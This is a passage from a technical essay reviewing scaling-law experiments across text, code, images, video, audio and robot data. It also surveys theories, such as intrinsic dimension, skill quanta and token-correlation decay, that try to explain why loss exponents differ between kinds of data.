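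There may also be no reason to expect the two measures to bend together, because neither has a natural unit. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the Epoch index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in ability as the step from 85 to 100. Similarly, the meaning of a given drop in loss depends on the floor, or irreducible loss. If the floor on OpenAI's sample were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the reducible loss. If it were 0.30, the same drop would remove about a sixth. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows where the floor is.

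## Training experiments comparing text, code, mathematics, images and video

The floor and the exponent of a loss curve could both differ between kinds of data, such as code, pictures or sound. To test this, researchers train one kind of model on several kinds of data and fit the same formula to each. The formula has fitted well in nearly every case, but the fitted numbers are hard to compare across kinds of data.

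### One formula for every kind of data

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI made the first broad comparison in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020). They trained transformers to predict the next token of images, videos and mathematics problems, and compared the results with those for GPT-3 and its smaller versions. The images were about 100 million web photographs shrunk to 8, 16 or 32 pixels on a side, and each token was one of a pixel's three colour values. The videos were about 100 hours of web footage, and a separate network first compressed each frame into 256 codes. A program generated the mathematics problems, which covered school subjects such as algebra, calculus and probability. Each token in these problems was a single character, and only the characters of the answer counted towards the loss.

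In every domain the loss closely followed a power law, with a constant floor everywhere except in language:

| Data | Fitted floor, nats per token | Compute exponent | Cut in the loss above the floor from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | none | 0.048 | 10% |
| Images, 8×8 pixels | 3.13 | 0.19 | 35% |
| Images, 16×16 pixels | 2.64 | 0.16 | 31% |
| Images, 32×32 pixels | 2.21 | 0.10 | 21% |
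| Video | 0.95 | 0.14 | 28% |
| Generated mathematics | 0.14 | 0.17 | 32% |

Video appears to improve about three times as fast as language, mostly because the language fit leaves out the floor, the level below which scaling cannot reduce the loss. The language curve had not visibly flattened even at the size of GPT-3, so the team could not estimate a floor and fitted the whole loss instead. The Chinchilla formula includes a floor and implies an exponent of about 0.15 with the published constants and 0.18 with the corrected ones, which puts text roughly level with video and generated mathematics.

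In absolute terms, the order reverses, and language loss falls more than video loss. Increasing training compute from 1 to 10 petaflop-days lowers the fitted video loss from 1.17 to 1.11 nats per token and the fitted language loss from 2.57 to 2.30.

### What one unit of loss measures

A text token usually covers several letters, whereas a token in these image experiments covers one colour of one pixel, so an 8×8 picture has 192 tokens and a 32×32 picture has 3,072. The larger pictures have a lower floor per token (2.21 nats against 3.13) but a floor per picture more than ten times higher (about 6,800 nats against 600). Whether they are easier or harder to predict therefore depends on the unit, and neither unit is the natural one.

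Resolution also changes the exponent, so converting units would not solve the problem. For the same photographs, the exponent drops from 0.19 to 0.10 as resolution rises. Henighan and colleagues estimated the compute needed to bring a model within 1 nat per picture of the floor. For 8×8 pictures it is about 1,900 petaflop-days, less than a third of Gopher's training compute. For 16×16 pictures it is 17 billion petaflop-days, and for 32×32 pictures it is $2.7 \times 10^{26}$. The last two figures are extrapolations far beyond the team's measurements, but they show that it makes little sense to speak of a single exponent for images. Video results depend in a similar way on the compression network, which discards some detail before training starts. The loss measures how well a model predicts the compressed codes, so a different compressor would give a different curve.

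The mathematics results show that a fitted floor need not be a property of the data. The question determines the answer, so a perfect solver would have a loss of zero. But the fit against compute gave a floor of 0.14, and the fit against model size gave 0.28. These figures come from test problems harder than any in training, so they probably reflect the gap between the two sets of problems and some error in the fit. Larger models did better on the harder problems, but only to the extent that they had learned the training problems better. Models of different sizes that had reached the same training loss did about equally well on them.

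The 2020 experiments also found that the best model size grew roughly as $C^{0.7}$ in every domain. The team considered this agreement its most surprising result, but it looks less secure today. Later work on text lowered the exponent from 0.73 to about 0.5 by correcting the parameter counts and training settings, and the image and video experiments had counted parameters in the same way as the original text experiments. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) converted the image and video fits to total parameter counts before using them for another purpose. A bias shared by all the experiments would push every domain's exponent towards the same number, so the agreement is weak evidence that the true exponents agree.

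### The last small part of an image's loss

Henighan and colleagues found that larger image models kept getting better at classification even above roughly 10 million parameters, where their loss on pixels had nearly reached its floor. They took models they had trained on 32×32 pictures, replaced the final layer with a classifier, and trained them further on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The classification error kept following a power law as the models grew. Models that learned the labels from scratch, without earlier training on pixels, overfitted and did not improve with size in the same way.

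Identifying which of ImageNet's 1,000 categories a picture belongs to takes at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, of information. The loss floor for a 32×32 picture is about 6,800 nats, most of it presumably fine detail such as the exact shade of each patch of grass. The information needed for classification could therefore make up only about a thousandth of the loss, so a model might learn to tell dogs from sheep while its average loss hardly changed.

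This result comes from one task at a very low resolution, and it required further training on labels. It still shows that distance from the loss floor is a poor guide to how useful further scaling would be. The same may well apply to camera recordings of a factory or a road, where most pixels are irrelevant to the decision being made.

### Code needs more data than prose

Code can use the same architecture, tokens and loss as prose, so the comparison between them should be cleaner. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models on code alone, with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters and 2 to 128 billion tokens. The training code came from public GitHub repositories. For the test they used 6.3 million tokens of private production code, which the models were unlikely to have seen. The Chinchilla form, fitted to all 117 losses, came out as

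$$L(N,D) = 0.219 + \frac{534.4}{N^{0.485}} + \frac{76.1}{D^{0.298}}.$$

The exponent on data is much smaller than the exponent on parameters, so the part of the loss due to limited data shrinks more slowly as tokens are added than the part due to limited parameters does as parameters are added. The data part soon dominates, and a growing compute budget has to go mostly into tokens. By the same algebra as for text, the optimal number of tokens grows as $C^{0.62}$, compared with about $C^{0.5}$ for Hoffmann's text models.

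Luo's team also fitted a newer formula, called Farseer, in which the benefit of more data depends on the size of the model. They then spent a budget of $5.36 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs three times over, on models with very different ratios of tokens to parameters:

| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Tokens | Measured loss | Farseer prediction | Chinchilla-form prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
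| 20 | 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 0.2568 | 0.2593 | 0.2657 |
| 150 | 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 0.2538 | 0.2535 | 0.2623 |
| 424 | 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 0.2585 | 0.2558 | 0.2629 |

Training at 150 tokens per parameter, the ratio Farseer had predicted would be best, gave a lower loss than training at 20, the usual ratio for text. The differences were small, with loss 1.2% higher at 20 and 1.9% higher at 424. Each row is a single run, Farseer predicted the wrong order for the other two runs, and the Chinchilla form had errors larger than most of the differences it was supposed to predict. The direction of the result is believable because all 117 smaller runs point the same way, but the exact ratio of 150 is less certain. A developer would probably care more that the model trained at 150 was almost three times smaller than the one trained at 20, and therefore much cheaper to run.

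The fits also do not determine the irreducible loss. It is 0.22 in the Chinchilla form, about seven-eighths of the measured loss of 0.254, and zero in Farseer.

These losses are far below those for prose. A loss of 0.254 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 78%, compared with about 14% for Chinchilla on text. Code is more predictable because syntax and common idioms fix many of its tokens, but the loss also depends heavily on the test set. OpenAI's recent models have a loss of about 0.76 on the company's own code, three times that of Luo's 2-billion-parameter model, which does not show that the smaller model is better at programming.

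According to Luo and colleagues, models need so much data to learn code because code is repetitive, and a model must process a great deal of ordinary code before it encounters anything new. Some of the effect may therefore come from the particular code dataset used. *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (2026) notes that in work by Bi and colleagues at the AI company DeepSeek, data exponents for text ranged from 0.42 to 0.55 depending on data quality.

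To test whether prose could make up for a shortage of code, the team repeated the full set of runs with 30% prose mixed in, and again with 70%. For very small models with little code to learn from, the 30% mixture lowered the loss on code. The advantage is clearest at 32 million parameters, but that size is below the stated range of the runs, so the result is extrapolated from the fitted surface. By 0.94 billion parameters, pure code was better at every ratio of code tokens to parameters.

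Programming languages also differ from one another. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code* (a separate paper, despite the shared title), trained 420 models, each on one language, covering seven languages, ten model sizes and six amounts of data. Python had the largest exponents, so it gained most from scale, and also the highest floor. Rust had notably smaller exponents, and C# had the lowest floor. The paper attributes this to strict languages giving programmers fewer ways to write the same thing, which makes them quick to learn and easy to predict. That is sensible, but a fit that cannot separate the exponent from the floor also tends to produce Python's combination of a large exponent and a high floor. The ranking would be more convincing with uncertainty ranges for each language.

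Yang and colleagues ran a second experiment that did not rely on fitted floors. They compared training twice on the same 64 billion tokens of one programming language with training on them once and adding 64 billion tokens of another language. For six of the seven languages, adding any other language gave a lower loss than a second pass. Java improved most, with a loss about a fifth lower when C# was added. Python was the exception, and adding most other languages made its loss slightly higher. A developer short of code in one language can therefore often add code from a similar one.

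### Whether vision needs more data than text

Image losses are also hard to compare with text losses, because many models now learn to generate images by removing noise rather than by predicting tokens. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, trained single models from scratch on a mixture of text, video and captioned images, using next-token prediction for the text and noise removal for the images. The text loss is a cross-entropy and the image loss is a squared error, so they have no common unit. Researchers can still compare the best split of a compute budget between model size and data, because rescaling a loss does not change which split minimizes it.

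For text, the best model size grew with training compute $C$ as $C^{0.47}$, and the best number of tokens grew as $C^{0.53}$. For images, the exponents were 0.37 and 0.63. With ten times the compute, the best number of tokens is therefore 3.4 times as large for text and 4.3 times as large for images.

The difference looks modest but compounds with model size. If $N \propto C^{a}$ and $D \propto C^{b}$, then eliminating C gives

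$$D \propto N^{b/a}.$$

The amount of training data a model needs grows with its parameter count $N$ as $N^{0.53/0.47} = N^{1.13}$ for text and $N^{0.63/0.37} = N^{1.70}$ for images. The number of image tokens needed for each text token therefore grows as $N^{1.70-1.13} = N^{0.57}$. Between 1 billion and 100 billion parameters, text data should grow about 180-fold and image data about 2,500-fold, which raises the ratio of image to text data 14-fold. At a trillion parameters, the ratio is 51 times whatever suits a 1-billion-parameter model. A model that handles both kinds of data has only one size, so its developer must either give it too few images or spend compute on more text than is efficient.

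However, the 14-fold figure is sensitive to small changes in the exponents. If the data exponent for images were 0.60 instead of 0.63, the factor would be between 5 and 6. Tong's team measured budgets only up to about $10^{21}$ FLOPs and located the optimum at each budget by fitting a parabola. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on simulated data with a known answer. When the exponents for size and data differ, the true curve is lopsided, so the parabola's minimum is in the wrong place. If the tested sizes are centred on the optimum, the error is the same factor at every budget and the exponents are still correct. If the sizes drift away from the optimum as budgets grow, the error grows too. In one simulation based on a published scaling law for multimodal models, the resulting misallocation would waste 10% of a very large training budget.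 For a nearly symmetric law fitted to Llama 3, the waste was 0.2%.

Tong and colleagues found that a mixture-of-experts architecture narrows the gap between text and images. Such a model contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a learned router sends each token through only a few of them, so the model's total size can grow much faster than the compute used per token. With 16 times as many experts as each token uses, the data exponents were 0.59 for text and 0.64 for images. The need for image data relative to text then rises only about fivefold over a hundredfold increase in active parameters. The gap narrows mainly because text needs more data, while the need for image data grows just as fast as before.

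### Later checks on images

Three studies from the second half of 2026 allow a check, although each gave its models a somewhat different task. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) fed images to mixture-of-experts models but measured the loss only on text, including the text that accompanied the images. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) also fed images to its models and measured the loss only on text. It used two designs, one with a visual encoder (a separate network already trained to turn pictures into useful features) and one that received raw patches of pixels. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) converted images into tokens and had its models predict both the image tokens and the captions.

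| Study | What the model predicts from image data | Data exponent for text | Data exponent for image data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, ordinary model | Images, by removing noise | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Tong and colleagues, mixture of experts | Images, by removing noise | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Wu and colleagues | Text that accompanies images | 0.35 | 0.31–0.38 |
| Chen and colleagues, with encoder | Text that accompanies images | 0.58 | 0.54 |
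| Chen and colleagues, without encoder | Text that accompanies images | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Image tokens and captions | 0.50 | 0.50 |

None of the later studies found that vision needs much more data than text, and Chen's found that it needs less. Text exponents in the table range from 0.35 to 0.59, a wider spread than the gap between text and images in any row. The choice of estimator alone can change the exponent. *More Than Seeing*, a follow-up by Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), analysed the same runs in two standard ways and obtained data exponents for text of 0.35 and 0.42. The published results that Czech's team collected also include an image model, trained by removing noise, with a data exponent of 0.43. The finding that vision needs more data than language therefore applies to one way of training on images, and it would be premature to plan a trillion-parameter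 model around it.

Chen and colleagues also show how much an exponent depends on what a model starts with. Models without the encoder had a higher loss on multimodal data at every budget tested, but their loss fell faster, so a steep curve can simply mean that a model started out worse. The fitted curves cross at about $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, beyond the measured range. They cross early for science and engineering questions, where the pictures are mostly symbols and simple diagrams, and much later for captions of natural photographs.

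Khandelwal's study comes closest to a like-for-like comparison because it uses one formula and one type of model for text, images and sound. It covers 268 runs on mixture-of-experts models with up to 8.3 billion parameters in total. The fitted constants imply that reducible loss falls with compute at exponents of about 0.17 for text, 0.20 for audio and 0.25 for images, so ten times the compute cuts it by 32%, 37% and 44% respectively. The team then predicted the losses of three further runs, and eight of the nine predictions were within 2.6% of the measured value, including those for a model with 12.6 billion parameters trained from scratch. This is good evidence of smooth scaling, but only over a short extrapolation. The team warns that other tokenizers could change all the constants.

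### Sound, repetition and mixing

Studies of audio disagree about how to use extra compute. Khandelwal and colleagues found that the best number of tokens grows only as $C^{0.38}$, so extra compute should go mainly into a larger model. *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* had reached the opposite conclusion, with an exponent that Khandelwal's paper quotes as 0.58. *LAION-Audio-XL* (2026) also got 0.58, in models that learn to match sounds with descriptions, and suggested that sound carries less information than text or that web recordings are noisy. That fit used errors on downstream tasks instead of loss, and only five model sizes. Khandelwal's team used cleaner audio and a sparser architecture. Either could account for the difference, but nobody has yet varied them one at a time.

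A result about repetition may matter more for physical-world data. Muennighoff's team had found that repeating a text dataset endlessly is worth about as much as one pass over 16 times as much fresh text. Using essentially the same formula, Khandelwal and colleagues found that the limit was 2.0 times for images and 2.8 times for audio. A second pass over the same images was worth 63% of a fresh one, a third 23% and a fifth 3%. If this holds generally, a laboratory with few recordings would gain much less from repeating them than a laboratory with little text would gain from repeating its text. It may not, since Khandelwal and colleagues cite evidence that mixture-of-experts models overfit repeated text faster than ordinary models do.

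Adding other kinds of data can also help when one kind is scarce, but the results depend on which kind is added to which. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) fixed the image data at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of text. The models got steadily better at both answering questions about images and producing them. Adding image generation, by contrast, did little for the other abilities. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that text and images interfere with each other overall, but when they separated understanding images from predicting image tokens, text helped the first and hurt only the second. In Tong's experiments, adding plain video did not harm prediction of web text like that used in training, though it slightly worsened prediction of a less familiar collection of notes. Adding web images with captions did more harm on both, apparently because captions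 are unusual prose.

The follow-up by Wu and colleagues isolates what images contribute. They trained matched pairs of models on the same documents, but for one model in each pair they replaced every image with blank padding. The two models' losses on ordinary text differed by at most about 0.1%. On text that accompanied images, the blanks raised the loss by 3.4% at the smallest training budget and by 8.1% at the largest, which was 24 times the smallest. Larger runs evidently got more out of the same images. In 2020 Henighan's team had estimated that a 32×32 image gave their best models about as much information about its caption as two or three words would.

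### Why code's progress needs another explanation

These experiments give no sign that sensory data are too messy for scaling laws, which removes one possible obstacle to AI that deals with the physical world. Pixels, video codes and sound all give smooth loss curves, and the loss above the irreducible floor falls at rates broadly similar to those for text. However, the experiments used existing recordings, and almost none measured whether a lower loss helps a machine to act, which is a question for experiments with robot world models.

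For code, the formula from Luo and colleagues implies that the reducible loss falls with compute at an exponent of about 0.18, the same as for text under the corrected Chinchilla constants. A steeper scaling curve therefore doesn't explain why AI has improved so quickly at programming. The supply of code is also a tighter limit than the supply of text. Under the formula, a model trained with Chinchilla's compute budget would need about 13 billion parameters and 7.6 trillion tokens of code, more than eight times the cleaned collection Luo's team used. These figures are only a rough guide, because they extrapolate a hundredfold from an imperfect fit. Still, if progress depended on pretraining alone, we would expect AI to have improved less at code than at prose.

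Most tokens in code are easy to predict, which may help a model write a long program without a mistake. But the shape of the pretraining curve cannot explain the pace of progress in coding. Later training probably explains much of it, because a computer can run the model's programs and reward those that pass tests.

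## Theories of why the kind of data sets the rate of improvement

Training runs show how fast loss falls for text, code or images, but they don't explain why each exponent has the value it does. A theory that could predict the exponent from a measurable property of the data would be most useful where data are expensive. A robotics laboratory could record a small sample, measure the property, and estimate how much a thousand times more data would help.

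Researchers have not settled on one theory. Some attribute the scaling exponent to how many independent ways the data vary, others to how much more often a model needs some skills than others, or to how far apart related words lie in a text. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists explanations of this kind but adds that the exponent may also depend on the architecture and optimizer, in which case measuring the data alone would not be enough to predict the exponent.

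### Data that vary in many independent ways

Sharma and Kaplan (2020) argued in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* that the exponent of the scaling law depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, d, which is the number of independent values needed to describe how the data varies. A short video of a cup turning on a table contains millions of pixel values, but the angle of the cup determines all of them, so the intrinsic dimension is one. If the brightness of the light can also change, the dimension is two.

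Their argument starts by cutting the space of possible inputs into small cubes with sides of length s. Filling a d-dimensional space takes about $s^{-d}$ cubes. If the model spends a fixed number of parameters on each cube, N parameters allow sides of length $s \approx N^{-1/d}$. Within each cube the model approximates the true function by a straight line or flat plane. For a smooth function, the error of that approximation is proportional to $s^2$, so the squared error is proportional to $s^4$:

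$$L \propto s^4 \propto N^{-4/d}.$$

Many neural networks do compute functions made of flat pieces, and the amount by which cross-entropy exceeds its minimum behaves like squared error when the predictions are nearly right. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) extended the argument from parameters to data. As the number of examples D grows, the distance from a new point to the nearest example shrinks as $D^{-1/d}$, which again gives an exponent of about 4/d.

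The exponent is 0.2 when d = 20 and 0.05 when d = 80. Halving the reducible loss takes $2^{d/4}$ times the parameters or data, which is 32 times for 20 dimensions and about a million times for 80. Under this theory, however, the power law should hold over a much wider range of model sizes for high-dimensional data before it flattens, because each doubling of resolution takes $2^d$ times the parameters.

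Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula on artificial data whose dimension they could control. A randomly initialised "teacher" network computed answers from 2 to 19 input numbers, and "student" networks of many sizes learned to imitate it. They then estimated the dimension d from the distances between neighbouring points in the students' last hidden layer, and found that it closely matched 4/α, where α is the fitted exponent. When they replaced squared error with other powers of the error, the exponent changed as the theory predicts. Results from a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled photographs, also agreed well with the formula.

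Language did not fit the theory's prediction that the exponent is about 4/d, where d is the dimension of the data. The exponent of 0.076 from the 2020 text experiments implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 inside a small GPT-2 model. The theory allows this, because 4/d is strictly a lower limit on the exponent, and data with a simple structure can do better. However, a lower limit is only a weak forecast. The measurement is also unreliable above about 20 dimensions, where it usually comes out too low, and it gave only about 7 within a single passage of text. Bahri and colleagues found the link between dimension and the data exponent less clear on real image collections than on artificial data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) points out that it isn't obvious what the smooth space would be for text, since tokens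 are separate symbols with nothing in between.

The estimated dimension also depends on whether the fit assumes a floor. The value of 53 comes from a fit without one. The corrected Chinchilla formula, which has a floor and a size exponent of 0.348, implies a dimension of 11 or 12 for much the same kind of data. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) also infers dimensions from published exponents, using 2/α, and gets 26 from the 2020 text exponent and 5.7 from Chinchilla's. It concludes that mathematics has a lower dimension than language, with video in between. Because these dimensions are calculated from the exponents, testing the theory requires measuring the dimension separately.

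### Common skills first, rare skills later

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a theory that needs no smooth space. They suppose that prediction relies on many separate skills, such as continuing a numbered list or recalling a particular fact. A model either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently needed skills first. If the k-th most common skill matters for a share of predictions proportional to $k^{-(a+1)}$, a model that has learned the first n skills still makes errors on all the rest. Adding up their frequencies gives

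$$L - E \propto \sum_{k>n} k^{-(a+1)} \propto n^{-a}.$$

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to N, and the size exponent is a. If a model also needs some minimum number of examples to learn each skill, the rarest skill it can learn from D examples has a frequency proportional to 1/D. So n grows as $D^{1/(a+1)}$, and the data exponent is a/(a+1).

The constant a describes how quickly skills become rare. With a = 0.4, halving the reducible loss takes 5.7 times the parameters or 11 times the data. With a = 0.1, many rare skills together matter a great deal, and halving the loss takes about 1,000 times the parameters or 2,000 times the data.

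Michaud's team built an artificial dataset with this structure. In each of its 500 tasks, a network had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits in a string of 100 was odd or even. The task frequencies followed the formula with a = 0.4. The networks learned each task abruptly, but the average loss fell smoothly, at roughly the predicted rates. The theory can therefore account for both sudden jumps in ability and smooth loss curves.

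The test on real language models was much rougher. The team took 10,000 tokens that a small model predicted well and grouped those that would change the model's parameters in similar ways during training. They treated each group as a skill and its size as the skill's frequency. On logarithmic axes, the sizes fell with a slope of −1.24, whereas the measured size exponent of 0.083 implied a slope of −1.08. The team put the uncertainty in the slope at 0.2 or more. The size exponent is the steepness of the slope minus one, so the groups are compatible with any exponent from about 0.04 to 0.44, which covers most of the values reported for text.

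Comparing the two exponents is a stricter check, because under the theory the data exponent is always smaller than the size exponent. Luo's fit for code agrees fairly well. Its size exponent of 0.485 implies a data exponent of 0.327, and the fitted value was 0.298. The corrected Chinchilla formula doesn't agree, because its size exponent implies a data exponent of 0.258 and the fitted value is 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly finds that the theory predicts the size exponent well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. It proposes a variant, the Domino model, in which networks start learning one skill as they finish another, and the two exponents are equal.

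Michaud and colleagues think their riskiest assumption is probably that skills are all-or-nothing. For most tokens they examined, the loss improved at several model sizes. If skills are all-or-nothing, several of them must contribute to each of those predictions. They also treated skills as independent, although some presumably build on others.

Even so, the idea remains in use, partly because it explains why repeating data has limits. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that another pass over the same text adds no new examples of rare skills. A larger model trained on a fixed collection therefore runs out of skills it can learn, even if it has capacity for more.

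### From word correlations to an exponent

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the data exponent from two measured properties of a text, with no adjustable constants. The proposed explanation is that more data lets a model use words further back in the text.

The first property is how quickly correlations fade with distance. A token strongly affects which token is likely to come next, but only slightly affects which is likely 30 places later. Cagnetta's team counted how often each pair of tokens occurs $n$ places apart, compared the counts with what chance would produce, and found the strongest pattern of association. Its strength fell roughly as $n^{-\beta}$.

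A limited sample hides weak correlations. With D tokens of training text, random error in the estimated frequencies is about $D^{-1/2}$, as in an opinion poll. A model can detect a correlation at distance n only if it is stronger than this error. Setting the two equal gives the greatest usable distance, n*:

$$n^{*-\beta} \approx D^{-1/2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n^{*} \propto D^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

The second property is how much a longer context helps. Even a perfect predictor that sees only the last n tokens remains uncertain about the next one. Call that uncertainty $H_n$, and its limit for very long contexts $H_\infty$. The team assumed that the excess shrinks as a power of n:

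$$H_n - H_\infty \propto n^{-\gamma}.$$

A model trained on D tokens can use about n* tokens of context, so its loss should be close to the uncertainty at that distance. Substituting n* for n gives

$$L(D) - H_\infty \propto \left(D^{1/(2\beta)}\right)^{-\gamma} = D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

The team measured both properties in TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

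| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| β, how fast correlations fade | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| γ, how fast uncertainty falls with context | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Predicted data exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 | 0.141 |
| Data needed to halve the excess loss | 42 times | 136 times |

For TinyStories, halving the excess uncertainty requires about 8.4 times as much usable context, because $8.4^{-0.325}$ is one half. Making that much context usable takes about 42 times as much data ($8.4^{2\beta}$). Wikipedia needs more data mainly because distant words help less there, so the usable context has to become almost 14 times longer.

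To check the predictions, Cagnetta's team trained language models on increasing amounts of each text. On WikiText, the fitted exponent was between 0.147 and 0.161, inside the predicted range of 0.116 to 0.166. On TinyStories, the first five points gave an exponent of 0.177 to 0.195, which agreed well with the prediction. Including all twelve points lowered the estimate to between 0.149 and 0.175. The team expects this kind of slowdown in improvement once the usable context approaches the longest the model can accept.

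They also compared how quickly models learned to predict from different lengths of context. The curves differed, but lay almost on top of one another after the team rescaled the data by $n^{2\beta}$ and the loss by $n^{-\gamma}$. Such a match is less likely to happen by chance than a single matching exponent. The fit was worse for LLaMA-style models on TinyStories, whose curves lined up best with β at about 0.65, well below the measured 0.88.

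The derivation assumes that models quickly learn to use whatever context the data make usable. If they learned this more slowly, the speed of that learning would set the exponent instead of γ and β. The team confirmed that the learning was fast enough on TinyStories for contexts of up to 12 tokens. However, the usable context in the study reached only a few tens of tokens, and the models were small, mostly between about 100 million and 600 million parameters. Current models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of 100,000 tokens or more. The WikiText estimate of γ also rests on only three points. The predicted range for the WikiText exponent is so wide that halving the excess loss could take from 65 to nearly 400 times as much data.

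These exponents are also hard to compare with others. The theory concerns loss above a floor, but Cagnetta and colleagues fitted γ and the learning curves as plain power laws, without subtracting a floor. Barkeshli and colleagues show that leaving out the floor can reduce a fitted exponent by more than half. The corrected Chinchilla formula includes a floor, and its data exponent of 0.366 means that less than 7 times the data halves the data penalty. The factors of 42 and 136 are therefore not estimates of how much more data a large developer would need.

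### Power laws from data that have none

The skill theory and the language theory both derive the power law in the loss from power laws in the data. Barkeshli's team tested whether the data must contain a power law for the loss to follow one. They built a random network of 8,192 points with about 50,000 links, and generated sequences by moving from point to point along randomly chosen links. The points have similar numbers of links, and correlations along the sequence decay exponentially, so the data contain no power law. When the team trained small transformers to predict the next point, the loss still closely followed power laws, with exponents of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data.

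Counting how often each point follows each other point would give an excess loss proportional to 1/D, where D is the amount of data. This is a power law with an exponent of 1. Bahri and colleagues had found the same exponent for small models with far more data than parameters, whatever the dataset. Some power laws come from ordinary statistical averaging, so a good fit on logarithmic axes is not evidence for any particular theory of the data.

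The experiment then moved towards real language in stages. The simplest text used only the frequencies of adjacent token pairs in web pages. Transformers with one or two layers, themselves trained on web pages, wrote the next two versions:

| Training data | Size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Walks on a random network | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text generated from token-pair frequencies | 0.98 | 0.55 |
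| Text written by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text written by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The kind of data mostly affects the size exponent, which fell by about half when the data changed from token pairs to real text, while the data exponent hardly changed. The training method also affects the size exponent. On real text, it was 0.35 under the standard way of setting up a network and about 0.5 under a newer rule that adjusts initial weights and learning rates to the network's width, a difference that a property of the text alone cannot explain.

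Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that today's language models all have the same exponents. The kind of data would then change only the coefficients, the numbers that multiply each term. They attribute the data exponent to softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. As the predicted probabilities become concentrated on a few tokens, the training signal weakens, and the loss falls as one over the cube root of training time. Since large models see new text at every step, the data exponent is also one third. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) sets out this mechanism and notes that Barkeshli's results do not explain why the exponent for real language is so small.

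The corrected Chinchilla exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, are both close to the predicted one third, and Liu and Gore get good fits to three families of language models with the exponents fixed in advance. The argument implies a compute exponent of one sixth, which is close to the values for text and code but further from the 0.25 that Khandelwal's team found for images. A fit with an adjustable floor can match the same data with a range of exponents, so the agreement is encouraging but not decisive. Liu and Gore call the idea a hypothesis that needs more verification.

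Even with a fixed exponent, developers could need more of one kind of data than another. If one kind had twice the coefficient of another, a developer would need eight times as much of it to reach the same data penalty, at every level of loss. Under the dimension theory, that ratio grows with every improvement.

### What follows for sensors and robots

All these theories were developed on artificial tasks, photographs or text, so applying them to robots relies mostly on analogy. Sensor data are high-dimensional, but in the dimension theory the number of pixels matters less than what the task requires. Predicting every pixel of the next video frame should involve more dimensions than only deciding how to move a gripper.

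Sharma and Kaplan also found a favourable exception, in which the correct answer was the sum of two functions, one with three inputs and one with six. The students improved about as fast as on the six-input function alone. That function set the exponent, even though the measured dimension was close to the total number of inputs. Some of a robot's work may split up like this, but grasping probably doesn't, because the right grip depends on position, shape and friction together.

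*Towards Generalizable Robotic Data Flywheel* (Xiao, Zhou and colleagues at ByteDance, 2026) comes closest to a direct test on real robots. It sorts the variation in robot demonstrations into objects, object positions and surroundings. On opening and closing tasks, the fitted exponent was 0.196 when only the objects varied, 0.172 when their positions varied too, and 0.087 when the surroundings also changed. At those exponents, ten times the data reduces error by 36% in the first case and 18% in the last.

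The exponent fell as more factors were varied, as the dimension theory predicts, but not in the predicted proportions. Xiao and colleagues describe objects by 3 factors, positions by 6 and surroundings by 5. If the exponent were inversely proportional to the running total of factors, it would have fallen to a third of its first value and then to about a fifth. Instead, it fell to 88% of its first value and then to a little under half. However, people chose these factors, and counting them does not measure intrinsic dimension. The type of task also mattered, since picking and placing with only the objects varied gave an exponent of 0.291.

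The effect of noise on the data exponent has been tested directly only on small photographs. When Bahri and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, the exponent changed strongly with the amount of noise. Merging the categories of a similar collection into broader groups left the exponent unchanged. The language theory, applied to sensors, suggests that noise need not change the exponent. If noise halves every correlation without changing how fast correlations fade, the model needs four times the data to detect each one, but β and the exponent stay the same. A better sensor would then reduce the data needed by a constant factor, whereas Bahri's result suggests that it could change the rate of improvement.

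Researchers have studied partial observation even less. A camera cannot measure the weight of a closed box. If nothing in the recording reveals the weight, the uncertainty is part of the loss floor. But a model with a long enough memory could infer the weight if the robot had lifted the box a minute earlier. In the language theory, such cases would affect γ, but measuring γ for a robot would require models that already predict its sensor data well.

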